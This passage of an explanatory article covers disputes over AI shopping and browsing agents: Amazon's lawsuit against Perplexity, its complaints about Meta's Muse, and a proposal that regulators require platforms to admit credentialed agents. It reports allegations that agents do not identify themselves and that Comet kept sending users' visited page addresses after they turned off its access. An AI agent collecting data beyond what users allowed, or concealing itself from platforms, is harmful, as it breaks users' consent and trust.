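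Amazon has some legitimate complaints about such agents. It says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also argues that agents, like food delivery apps, should respect a business's decision not to take part. That argument is fair for a single restaurant but weaker for a platform that many buyers and sellers would find hard to avoid.

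The credentials that Kapoor and colleagues want agents to carry would settle one complaint by identifying agents, but they would also make it easy for a platform to turn agents away. Credentials would therefore help clients only if a regulator also limited the platform's right to refuse agents.

On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which also accused the company of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On December 1 the judge narrowed the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

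For now, an American platform can apparently prohibit agents in its terms of service and block the ones it detects. The August ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of claim, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to let any agent in. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to create such an obligation.

A rule like that would probably also have to set conditions for the agents, because their makers have their own interests. In November two Californians sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet kept sending the company the full address of every page they visited after they had turned off its access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that no court has ruled on the claims. If the claims are true, a law requiring platforms to admit every agent would have made them admit one that was collecting data against its users' wishes.
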